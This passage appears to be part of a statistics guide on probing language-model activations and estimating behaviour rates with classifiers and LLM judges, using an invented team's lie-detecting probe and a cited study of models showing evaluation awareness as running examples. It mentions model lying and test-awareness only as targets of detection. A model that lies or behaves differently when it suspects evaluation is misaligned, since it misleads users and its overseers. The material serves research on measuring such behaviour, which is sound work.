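Power calculations depend on assumptions about the probe and the data. A positive control avoids some of them by running the same procedure on information known to be in the activations. If the procedure fails to detect that information, its failure to detect something else is little evidence that the other thing is absent.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) uses positive controls to study whether a language model represents the consequences of an action it doesn't choose. Each text, or "world", lists rules that lead from two possible first actions, A and B, through chains of states to rewards. Google's Gemma 4 31B picks an action, and a probe reads the model's activations just before the answer.

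Sion's first probe had to identify a state on the path that the model rejected. It was right about both worlds in 2% of 293 matched pairs, while a baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice was right in 19.5%. The number of pairs met the minimum that Sion had set in advance. But later checks on other data showed that this kind of probe couldn't reliably identify even states printed in the prompt. The probe would probably have failed whether or not the model represented the rejected path, and testing more pairs wouldn't have changed that.

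Sion then redesigned both the probe and the task. In each new pair of worlds, two states on the rejected path swap roles, so that one leads to a reward in the first world and the other does in the second. The probe has to identify which of the two states leads to the reward, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. As a positive control, the same kind of probe had to identify the first state on the chosen path from 12 candidates. Sion required 80% accuracy on this control before interpreting the main result.

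In the first run, the probe scored 47.9% on the rejected path and only 39.9% on the control, so Sion classed the result as inconclusive. The control score was low partly because Sion had picked the layer by its scores on the main task, which were all close to chance. Another layer reached 75.2% on the control. Control accuracy also rose with more training data, from 39.4% with about 218 training worlds to 62.1% with 421 and 75.2% with 852.

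For the next run, Sion added 3,000 worlds and chose the layer by its score on the control. The probe was then 88.6% accurate on the control in new worlds and 52.1% accurate on the rejected path, with a 95% interval of 48.0% to 55.7%. The control result shows that the probe works on a related task, and given the interval, its true accuracy on the main task is unlikely to be above about 56%. Together, these results are more informative than the p-value of 0.18, which shows only that the score on the main task is compatible with chance.

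The control was easier than the main task, however, because the prompt directly gives the state that follows the chosen action. In a second control, closer to the main task, the probe had to identify which state continues the chosen path, and it scored 75.6%. With the rules in a different order, the probe reached 70.3% on the rejected path, but the new order also changed the representations of the candidate states that the probe received. Sion therefore doesn't conclude that the model lacks a representation of the rejected path.

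Sion decided against a final test on about 600 new groups of related worlds. If the true advantage over chance was 0.02, as the earlier data suggested, the test would have had only about 35% power. Reaching 80% power at Sion's 2.5% significance level would have taken roughly 1,900 groups. A negative result from the smaller test could easily have looked like a refutation.

The invented team could build a control with adjustable strength. It would pick half of the transcripts at random, add a fixed vector to their activations, and train the probe to tell the two halves apart. By repeating this while scaling up the vector, the team could find the weakest signal that its pipeline detects 80% of the time. If lying produced a signal of at least that strength and similar form, the pipeline would probably have found it. But a real signal may be harder to find than an artificial one of the same strength,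 since it probably varies from one lie to the next.

### Comparing two probes on the same examples

A small difference between two probes raises the same problem of power. Suppose the invented team finds that layer 20 classifies 140 of its 200 transcripts correctly and layer 10 classifies 130, a difference of 5 percentage points. Because both probes labelled the same transcripts, the team can compare them one by one:

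| | Layer 10 right | Layer 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 right | 120 | 20 |
| Layer 20 wrong | 10 | 50 |

The 170 transcripts on which both probes are right or both are wrong don't favour either layer. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 30 disagreements. If the layers are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. With b disagreements in favour of layer 20 and c in favour of layer 10, the difference b − c then has a standard deviation of √(b + c), and the test statistic is:

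χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the two-sided 5% level. Here χ² is 10²/30 = 3.33 (p = 0.07), so the difference is not significant. To reach significance, layer 20 would have to have been correct in at least 21 of the 30 disagreements.

To plan a larger study, give each transcript +1 if only layer 20 is right, −1 if only layer 10 is right, and 0 otherwise. If the true difference in accuracy is g and the probes disagree on a share q of transcripts, these scores have an average of g and a variance of q − g². With no true difference, the variance is q. The number of shared test examples needed is therefore:

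n = [z₁√q + z₂√(q − g²)]² / g²

For a two-sided test, z₁ is 1.96. With g = 0.05, q = 0.15 and 80% power, the formula gives about 470 examples. If the probes disagreed on 30% of examples instead of 15%, the test would need about 940. Testing each probe on separate examples would take about 1,375 per probe, or 2,750 in total, because differences in difficulty between the two test sets would no longer cancel out.

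With 200 transcripts, the team has only about a 45% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. A significant result would also tend to exaggerate the difference, because with 30 disagreements the observed gap has to be at least 6 points to be significant, already more than the true 5.

These calculations assume independent test examples, two fixed probes, and layers chosen before looking at the scores. If the 200 transcripts come from only 20 scenarios, the team may need several times as many transcripts. McNemar's test also does not account for the choice of training examples, so it cannot show on its own that one layer is better in general.

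Some comparisons fail at any practical sample size because both scores are at the ceiling. When every sentence mentioned a demographic group, Hai and Li's probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, although the separations differed by a factor of almost five. A separation of 4 already gives an AUROC of 0.998, so equal scores on this test don't show that two models encode an attribute equally strongly. Harder test examples would help more here than more easy ones.

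### Planning a comparison from a pilot

Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had no quantitative method for choosing the size of a probing dataset. Their own method starts from a pilot study and has four steps:

1. Run both probes on a small dataset and record the difference in accuracy.
2. If the difference is tiny, such as half a point, repeat the pilot on other samples or folds. If the probes stay almost indistinguishable, stop, because there may be no difference to find.
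3. Otherwise, use a generalisation bound to find how many training examples would bring each probe within half the observed difference of the best accuracy it could reach. If both probes are that close, the better one should stay ahead.
4. Add validation and test sets, each a quarter of the size of the training set in their experiments.

They then checked the recommended sizes by simulating power. The simulation draws test examples repeatedly from an existing dataset, applies McNemar's test to each draw, and counts how often the result is significant. They repeated it with different training seeds. (The paper prints the test statistic with proportions in place of counts. In that form it could never exceed 1, so no result would be significant.)

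The bound in step 3 comes from a counting argument. For any one classifier, the probability that its accuracy on n training examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If there are F possible classifiers, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most F times as large. Setting that probability to δ and solving for ε gives the largest error that the training accuracy of any classifier is likely to have. The classifier that does best in training can trail the truly best one by at most twice this error:

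bound = √(2 ln(2F/δ) / n)

Zhu and colleagues apply this to logistic regression with D features. The classifier has D + 1 weights, including the constant, and each is a 32-bit number with 2³² possible values. Any value of one weight can be combined with any values of the others, so there are 2^(32(D + 1)) possible classifiers. The paper gives the number as 2³² × (D + 1), which adds the possible values of each weight instead of multiplying them.

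For D = 4,096, n = 65,536 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the printed count gives a bound of 0.039, or about 4 percentage points, while the correct count gives about 1.7. Two accuracies cannot differ by more than 1, so the corrected bound places no limit on the error. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 73 million training examples, rather than the 40,000 stated in the paper.

The paper's recommended dataset sizes depend on the same count. In one case, Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a version they had damaged by training it briefly on scrambled text. Based on a 13-point gap in a pilot, they recommended 22,263 training examples. The corrected bound would give about 8 million, although their own simulations reached sufficient power with 1,024 training and 256 test examples.

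These simulations don't depend on the bound, so their results survive. They show how much the required size varies between comparisons:

| Comparison | Task | Test examples and power |
|---|---|---|
| BERT against damaged BERT | Detect two swapped words | 256 are enough |
| GloVe word vectors against the same vectors with noise of variance 0.1 | Past or present tense | 1,024 are enough |
| The same with noise of variance 0.03 | Past or present tense | Up to 16,384 needed |
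| BERT against GloVe | Past or present tense | 1,024 are too few, 4,096 are enough |
| Logistic regression against a small neural network, both on BERT | Detect two swapped words | About 16,400 are too few |

Zhu and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that the sizes it recommended always gave a power above 0.8 when there was a real difference to detect. This is weak support, because any sufficiently large size would pass that check. The recommendations were also unstable. For BERT against GloVe, they ranged from 158,315 training examples when the measured gap was 4.9 points to 4.6 million when it was 0.9, because the bound makes the required number proportional to 1/gap².

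The invented team can still use their framework to plan. It can treat the four counts in its table as pilot data, draw 470 transcripts from them at random with replacement, apply McNemar's test, and repeat the draw and the test 1,000 times. The share of significant results estimates the power of a study with 470 transcripts. That power will be about 80% if the pilot's difference is the true one.

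That condition is unlikely to hold exactly. The 95% interval for the team's 5-point difference runs from about −0.3 to 10.3 points. About 110 transcripts would be enough if the true difference were 10.3 points, but no number would be enough if it were zero. It is safer to use the pilot only to estimate how often the probes disagree, and to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Simulating a study of 200 transcripts from the same pilot would add no information, because the resulting power of about 45% follows from the p-value of 0.07.

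Other generalisation bounds don't help choose a sample size either. The margin-based bound from an earlier section was too loose to limit the error in the invented study. Hai and Li also prove a lower bound. For any learning method, there is a dataset on which its error exceeds the best possible error by at least a constant times √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions in which the data vary. The constant in their proof is only about 0.006, so the result describes how error shrinks with more data but doesn't give a practical sample size.

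### Extending a learning curve

A team can estimate the value of more training data directly by training probes on subsets of different sizes. The invented team could set aside 40 transcripts for testing, then train on 20, 40, 80 and 160 of the others, averaging over many random subsets at each of the smaller sizes. To predict the accuracy with more data, researchers often fit a curve of this form to the error rate:

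error = c + a/nᵇ

Here n is the number of training examples, c is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and a and b determine how quickly the rest of the error disappears. Sion's positive control provides three points for such a curve, at 218, 421 and 852 training worlds. A later run roughly tests the prediction. Sion doesn't say how many training worlds that run used, but it was probably about 2,500, judging by the number of groups and the share of worlds that were usable elsewhere.

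The table shows two curves fitted to the first three points. One assumes that the error eventually reaches zero. The other also estimates c, at 10%.

| Training worlds | Measured accuracy | Curve with c = 0 | Curve with c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 | 39% | 40% | 39% |
| 421 | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| 852 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| about 2,500 | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| 10,000 | not measured | 95% | 88% |

Both curves are within about one percentage point of the data used to fit them. The second fits exactly, but a curve with three adjustable numbers can almost always fit three measurements exactly. Its prediction for 2,500 worlds is worse than the first's and falls just below the measured result's 95% interval of 85.5% to 91.5%. For 10,000 worlds, the two predictions differ by 7 percentage points. The first three measurements showed that more data would help, but were not enough to show where the improvement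 would stop.

Extrapolation is harder for the invented team. With 40 test transcripts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points. Using the same test transcripts at every training size cancels some of this error, but doubling the training set may improve accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, which the remaining error could hide. All the probes trained on 160 transcripts also use the same 160, so averaging their accuracies can't reduce the effect of an unlucky selection.

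If scores clearly rise as labels are added, that is good evidence that a low score is due partly to a shortage of training data. A curve that stays flat near chance is harder to interpret. On the smallest model in Wu and Wei's study, a team that tested 20, 40, 80 and 160 labels would have seen almost no improvement. If it had extrapolated from those results, it would have predicted a score near chance however many labels it used, although thousands of labels would have revealed a clear signal.

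## Estimating how often a model does something from few labels

The invented team's balanced set of 200 transcripts can't show how often the model lies. Suppose the team later builds a better classifier and runs it on 100,000 ordinary replies from the same model. The classifier flags 6,000 of them, and the team might report that the model lies in 6% of replies, although the share flagged may differ from the true rate. Researchers report rates of refusal, flattery and other behaviours in the same way, often using a second language model, known as a judge, to read and label each output.

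The share of replies that a classifier flags as lies can be far from the true share, because the classifier misses some lies and flags some honest replies by mistake.

### From the flagged share to the true rate

Sensitivity, Se, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, which is the same as recall. Specificity, Sp, is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, so 1 − Sp is the false-positive rate. If the true rate is π, correctly flagged lies make up π × Se of all replies, and wrongly flagged honest replies make up (1 − π)(1 − Sp). The flagged share q is the sum of the two:

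q = π Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%, the classifier would flag 4% of replies from a model that never lies and 90% of replies from one that always does. To recover the true rate, the team subtracts the 4% and divides by the 86-point range between the two extremes. In general:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen gave this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), a paper on medical tests. The correction fails when Se + Sp = 1, because the denominator is then zero. Such a classifier flags the same proportion of cases as of non-cases, so the share it flags does not depend on the true rate.

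The raw share is too high for rare behaviours and too low for common ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which overstates any rate below 75%. The invented team's classifier overstates any rate below about 29%.

When a behaviour is very rare, false alarms alone could explain the result. In the study of evaluation awareness by Heidari and colleagues, the grader flagged signs of suspicion in 0.17% of one model's replies. A grader with a specificity of 99.83% would flag the same share even if none of the replies showed suspicion.

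### What 100 labels can establish

The invented team estimates its classifier's sensitivity and specificity from 50 lies and 50 honest replies. The classifier gets 45 of the lies and 48 of the honest replies right, so the estimates are 90% for sensitivity and 96% for specificity. The corrected rate is 0.02/0.86, or about 2.3%. If that is right, nearly two thirds of the 6,000 flags are false alarms.

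The Wilson interval for a specificity of 48 out of 50 runs from 87% to 99%. At the upper end, the corrected rate is 5.5%. At any specificity of 94% or less, false alarms account for all the flags, and the formula gives zero or a negative number. The uncertainty in specificity alone therefore allows any rate from zero to about 5.5%. Uncertainty in sensitivity has little effect here, since varying it across its Wilson interval, 79% to 96%, would move the corrected rate only between 2.2% and 2.7%.

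Lee and colleagues combine these sources of error in one formula. With N unlabelled outputs, n₊ labelled cases and n₋ labelled non-cases, it is:

variance = [q(1 − q)/N + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/n₋ + π² Se(1 − Se)/n₊] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

For the invented team, the three terms contribute these amounts to the standard error:

| Source of error | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Flagged share, from 100,000 outputs | 0.09 points |
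| Sensitivity, from 50 lies | 0.11 points |
| Specificity, from 50 honest replies | 3.15 points |

Running the classifier on a million outputs would reduce the first row to 0.03 points but leave the total at 3.15. To estimate the rate to within 1 point either way, the team would need roughly 2,000 labelled honest replies. If it can label only 100 replies, it should include about ten honest replies for every lie, according to Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels. This would lower the standard error to about 2.35 points.

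Their recommended 95% interval adds a few artificial results to each count, as the Agresti–Coull interval does. For the invented team, it runs from zero to 7.1%. The upper end is a little too high to be plausible, since even with no false alarms, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would imply a rate of only 6.7%. The normal approximation behind the interval is rough with so few labels.

Negative estimates are common. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the correction for producing them and for treating sensitivity and specificity as known when both are estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four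 corrected rates were negative.

The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, because it cannot produce a positive rate from a flagged share of zero, whatever the sensitivity and specificity. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, where the judge found no defects in a batch in which human reviewers had confirmed 23.

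*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes the uncertainty in its classifier's error rates in the final interval. The classifier decided which of 65,704 pairs of review comments made similar points. On labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers resampled the reviewed papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on those counts, and applied the correction to each result. They set the estimate to zero when the share of pairs flagged as similar was below the measured false-positive rate of 3.2%. The Wilson interval for that rate is 1% to 9%, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that similar pairs are absent.

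### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the labels is to estimate the classifier's average error directly, without separating sensitivity from specificity. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), researchers label a random sample of the same outputs whose rate they want to know. Each labelled output has a true label, 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply, and a label from the classifier. PPI adds the average difference between them to the flagged share of the unlabelled outputs:

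estimate = q + average of (true label − classifier's label)

Suppose the hypothetical team reads 500 of its replies, drawn at random, and finds 12 lies. The classifier flagged 30 of the 500, so its average error is (12 − 30)/500, or −3.6 percentage points. Adding this to the classifier's 6% gives an estimate of 2.4%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, split the variance into two terms. With N unlabelled and n labelled outputs, and s² for the variance of the errors, it is:

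variance = q(1 − q)/N + s²/n

Only the first term shrinks as the team runs its classifier on more outputs. That term is already negligible here, with a standard error of 0.08 points compared with 0.90 for the second.

The team could also ignore the classifier and report 12/500, an estimate with variance π(1 − π)/n. When unlabelled outputs are plentiful, PPI is more precise than this only if the classifier's errors vary less than the true labels do. For a rare behaviour, that roughly means the classifier must make fewer mistakes than there are cases of the behaviour. The invented classifier mislabels about 4.1% of replies, while only 2.3% are lies, so PPI gives a less precise estimate than the 500 labels alone. If half the replies were lies, the same classifier would mislabel 7% of all replies, and PPI would be as precise as using about three and a half times as many labels without it.

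A refinement called PPI++ reduces the error that a weak classifier adds to the estimate. The PPI estimate equals the share of lies in the labelled sample plus an adjustment, which is the flagged share of the unlabelled outputs minus the flagged share of the labelled ones. If the classifier had flagged only 25 of the 500 labelled replies (5%), the sample would seem to contain fewer lies than usual, and PPI would raise the estimate by one percentage point. But most flags are false alarms, so most of the shortfall in flags is probably noise. PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ. With many unlabelled outputs, the best λ is the covariance between the true labels and the classifier's labels, divided by the variance of the classifier's labels. Here λ is 0.35, so PPI++ would raise the estimate by only 0.35 points.

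The table compares the methods for 500 random labels and 100,000 unlabelled outputs, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%.

| Method | Standard error, 2.3% are lies | Standard error, 50% are lies |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.04 points | 1.33 points |
| PPI | 0.90 points | 1.19 points |
| Labels alone | 0.67 points | 2.24 points |
| PPI++ | 0.57 points | 1.14 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. With the best λ, PPI++ is at least as precise as both PPI and an estimate from the labels alone, but a team using it has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels.

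### Coverage with language-model judges

Both corrections usually produce intervals that contain the true rate about as often as they should. Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated how often each of six models won. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's errors and hid the rest. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

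Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with three pairs of models, two judges and 1,000 splits. Each pair had 414 to 494 comparisons, so 10% meant 41 to 49 human labels. The intervals were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time. Those based on the raw judgments never contained it in three of the six combinations of judge and pair. The PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time in all six, and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they barely narrowed down the win rate.

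An interval can have good coverage even if the judge didn't help. The ordinary formula, applied to 41 to 49 human labels alone, would give a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. Chen and colleagues' judges were weak, with Se + Sp between 1.14 and 1.46, and seem to have added little or nothing to the human labels.

Lee and colleagues calculated when a judge corrected by their method estimates a rate better than the same number of human labels used directly. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than 85% of the time, even with unlimited unlabelled outputs and a true rate of 50%, the most favourable rate for the judge. At a true rate of 2.3%, it must be right more than about 98% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the requirement, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

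*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reports that PPI's 95% intervals had coverage of 89%, 95% and 90% on three benchmarks with 5% of the items labelled. These figures are too imprecise to show whether PPI fell short of 95%. The margin of error around the 89% figure, for example, runs from 78% to 100%.

### When the labelled set is very small

PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than labels alone only when there are many labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, note that people most want the method when labels are scarce. If there are too few labels to estimate the rate, there may also be too few to estimate λ, and a badly chosen λ adds noise.

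They calculated how good the classifier must be for the benefit to outweigh this drawback. When the true labels and the predictions both follow bell curves and unlabelled data are unlimited, the correlation between them must be above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. Binary labels need a different calculation, but the same trade-off applies.

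Mani and colleagues found a second problem: using the same labels to choose λ and compute the estimate biases the estimate and tends to make the usual intervals too narrow. Cross-fitting removes the bias by using one half of the labels to choose λ for the other half, and vice versa. Each λ is then chosen from half as many labels, so the required correlation for 20 bell-curve labels rises to 0.35.

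The invented classifier's correlation with the true labels is about 0.55, well above these thresholds. But lies are so rare that a random sample of 20 replies would contain none 62% of the time. PPI++ would then set λ to zero and estimate a rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. The Wald interval fails in the same way after a perfect score.

Arawjo designed a version of PPI++ that pulls λ towards a more stable value when labels are few, and accounts for the uncertainty in λ. His software still does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, he considers a judge worthwhile if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For the invented classifier, the squared correlation is 0.30 when 2.3% of replies are lies and 0.74 when half are, so the same classifier could be of doubtful use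 for a model that rarely lies and work well for one that lies often.

### Error rates that differ between models

A team that only wants to know which of two models lies more might hope that the classifier's errors cancel out. They do so only if sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models and the true rates are equal. (With equal error rates and different true rates, the raw difference has the right sign but is too small.)

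Suppose models A and B each lie in 2% of replies, but the classifier's specificity is 96% on A and 98% on B, perhaps because A's style looks evasive. The classifier flags 5.7% of A's replies and 3.8% of B's. With 100,000 replies from each model, that gap is about 20 standard errors, even though the models lie equally often. Differing error rates can also hide a real gap. If A lies in 4% of replies and B in 2%, and specificity is 98% on A and 96% on B, the classifier flags 5.5% of A's replies and 5.7% of B's.

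Correcting both models with one shared estimate of sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) makes this worse. The 1 − Sp term cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by Se + Sp − 1. For any judge better than chance, this enlarges the difference and cannot reverse its sign.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with real judges. It compared the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals for PPI++, which used separate labels for each model.

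| Subject | Judge | True difference | Raw judgments | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Every interval for the raw judgments and the shared correction excluded zero, so in biology both methods gave false confidence that the better model was worse. The Rogan–Gladen correction with separate labels for each model removed that false confidence, but its interval for Mistral Large ran from −64 to 53 points. In biology, PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overestimated the difference.

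Fiedler recommends estimating Se + Sp − 1 separately for each model, with intervals, before trusting a shared correction. In biology, this check would have clearly shown a problem, because with Mistral Large as the judge the value was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In maths, the interval for the difference between the two models included zero, but the shared correction still produced a false gap. With few labels, the interval can easily include zero even when the models differ. The invented team would need about 1,100 labelled honest replies from each model to distinguish a specificity of 96% from one of 98% with 80% power.

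Even a judge that agrees closely with human raters can produce false positives. Arawjo simulated statistical tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a better judge adds less random noise, which shrinks the standard error and makes a small remaining bias towards one condition look more significant. In one of his demonstrations, a real judge with "substantial" agreement produced a highly significant result where there was no difference, even though the imagined researchers had used a held-out validation set and two human raters.

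### Labels from a different source

At a rate of 2.3%, the hypothetical team would have to read about 2,150 random replies to find 50 lies. By then it could estimate the rate from those labels alone, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Teams therefore tend to collect their positive examples elsewhere, for instance by telling the model to lie, which can invalidate the correction.

The harm depends on how the labelled examples differ from the ordinary outputs. If only the proportion of cases differs, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, but PPI does not. On the balanced set of 100, the invented classifier missed five lies and raised two false alarms, so it undercounted lies by three percentage points. PPI adds those three points to the 6% of ordinary outputs the classifier flagged and estimates 9%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate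 is 2.3%. Lee and colleagues found this bias in a simulation that held the true rate at 50% in the outputs of interest and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, while their method was not.

Often the labelled examples within each class also differ from the model's ordinary outputs, and then both corrections fail. If the 50 honest replies were plain factual answers, while the ordinary outputs include jokes and fiction that the classifier mistakes for lies, the real specificity might be 94% and the model might never lie. If the 50 lies were told on instruction and the classifier catches only 45% of spontaneous ones, the corrected rate should be 4.9% instead of 2.3%. The sharp falls in earlier transfer tests make such a drop in sensitivity plausible. More labels from the same source would narrow the interval without removing the error.

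The way labels are collected can cause a similar mismatch. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge's sensitivity of about 20% was the share of failure patterns it recognised, but the correction needed the share of faulty conversation turns it recognised. Nobody had measured the judge's specificity either. The study therefore presents its corrected rates, which are three to six times the raw ones, only as a rough illustration. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have led people to agree with it and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

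The invented team can avoid these mismatches by drawing its labels at random from the 100,000 replies, and it can get a narrower estimate from the same number of labels by sampling flagged and unflagged replies separately. Suppose it reads 250 of each and finds 87 lies among the flagged replies and none among the others. The Wilson interval for the flagged replies is 29% to 41%, so flagged lies make up 1.8% to 2.5% of all replies. By the rule of three, unflagged lies could add as much as 1.1 percentage points. The overall rate is then probably between 1.8% and 3.6%. If the team had instead drawn 500 replies without regard to the flags and found 12 lies, the range would be 1.4% to 4.1%.

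## How to report small classifier experiments

Readers can allow for a small test set, related examples or a search over 32 layers only if the paper reports them. In at least one field, small studies report higher accuracies than large ones, which is some evidence that readers need to make these allowances.

### Accuracy and sample size in published studies

Varoquaux found a median sample size of 89 across 642 brain-imaging studies, which he collected from four reviews and a literature search. Among the studies from the reviews, those with small samples typically reported higher accuracy. Studies of depression were an exception, but none of them had a large sample.

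More training data usually improves a classifier, so accuracy should, if anything, rise with sample size. One explanation for the fall in reported accuracy is selective publication, where significant results are more likely to be published. Suppose many teams run the invented study on different transcripts, each with a probe whose true accuracy is 60%, and journals publish only results that beat chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 40 test transcripts, a probe needs at least 26 correct answers, or 65%, so every published accuracy is too high. About 32% of the teams reach that threshold, and their average accuracy is 69%. With 200 transcripts, 86% of the teams get published, with an average of 61%. With 1,000, nearly all do, and the average is 60%. A reader who plotted the published results would see accuracy fall as sample size grew, even though every probe had the same true accuracy.

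Varoquaux also offers a rival explanation, that large studies tend to include more varied patients and scans, which makes the task harder. Running the same analysis on a large mixed sample and a small uniform one would help to separate the two explanations, but he found very few studies that had done so. One that did, on autism, got better predictions by pooling data from several sites, which is evidence against the rival explanation, but only for that disorder. Probing results are ambiguous in the same way, because a small dataset written from one template is also more uniform than a large one. A high score on it could come from luck, selection or easy examples.

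The closest comparable evidence on lying comes from Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. They reviewed 25 years of research on classifiers that detect lies in people's statements, covering 289 reports and 6,136 classifiers. Using 3,653 of these classifiers, they estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on balanced classes. They did not test whether accuracy depends on sample size.

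Loconte and colleagues' comparison of data sources may show the opposite relation from the one in brain imaging, with higher accuracy in larger datasets. Adjusted for other differences between studies, predicted accuracy was 62.0% for in-person experiments and 80.5% for online experiments, which also had larger datasets (a median of 1,031 statements against 277). They suggest that larger training sets may have helped. But size can't explain the whole pattern, because in-person data from natural settings had the smallest median, 179 statements, and a predicted accuracy of 75.4%. The estimate for in-person experiments is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 45% to 76%.

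Loconte and colleagues did not test for publication bias, because the studies rarely reported p-values. They included preprints and every classifier that a report described, which reduces the problem but can't recover classifiers that nobody wrote up. Other researchers could use the team's published data to check whether accuracy falls as test sets grow. This check doesn't require p-values, but a fall would have more than one possible explanation.

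### What to include

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. The checklist is for research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. That includes probing studies that draw conclusions about a language model from a probe's score.

The table lists what a small classifier study should report, the error that each item can expose, and the closest items in the checklist.

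| What to report | Error it can expose | Checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples by class, group and source | A class that comes from a single source, or a large n from a few groups | 3a, 3e |
| The rule for splitting the data | Related examples in both training and test sets | 5c, 6b |
| Every layer and setting tried | A best score that luck could produce | 5a, 5e |
| How the team chose the final probe | Choices that used the test labels | 5d, 6a |
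| The interval, its method and what it covers | Error bars that reflect only new splits or seeds | 1a, 7b |
| Null and baseline scores | A score that word counts or an untrained network could match | 5f |
| Results for every seed | One lucky run | No separate item |
| Results on other kinds of example, including failures | A probe that works only on its own dataset | 8a, 8b |
| Data and code | Mistakes that the text does not reveal | 2a–2e |

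Counts by class and source are easy to provide and can expose a serious flaw. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 74 used a group of datasets called Deceptive Opinion Spam. Its genuine reviews come from TripAdvisor, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones. Two of the four cells in a table of class by source would therefore be empty. A classifier could succeed by recognising which group wrote a review, and Loconte and colleagues warn that accuracy on these datasets may be too high. The invented study has the same flaw, since a table of class by system prompt would also have two empty cells.

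Error bars need more explanation than most other items, because "70% ± 2" could refer to the standard deviation over seeds, the standard error over folds or half the width of a 95% interval. With five seeds, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error of the mean. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a submission checklist with guidelines on error bars. Authors should state which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as the split or the starting weights, how they calculated them and what assumptions they made. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

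A paper can follow these guidelines and still mislead readers about the margin of error. Hai and Li, for example, clearly described their ± 0.004 as the spread over seeds, but it was far smaller than the error from sampling the sentences. It helps to state what an interval leaves out as well. For example, the invented team could write that its interval covers new scenarios of the same type but not new kinds of lie.

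A table in an appendix is enough to list every layer and setting, and it lets readers judge how much the result depends on the researchers' choices. Those choices can change a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question and reached different results.

### Where published guidance differs

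*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives recommendations for experiments in which a language model answers a set of questions, including using clustered standard errors when the questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage. These experiments don't involve fitting a probe, so a team that fits one also has to report how it split the data and chose a layer.

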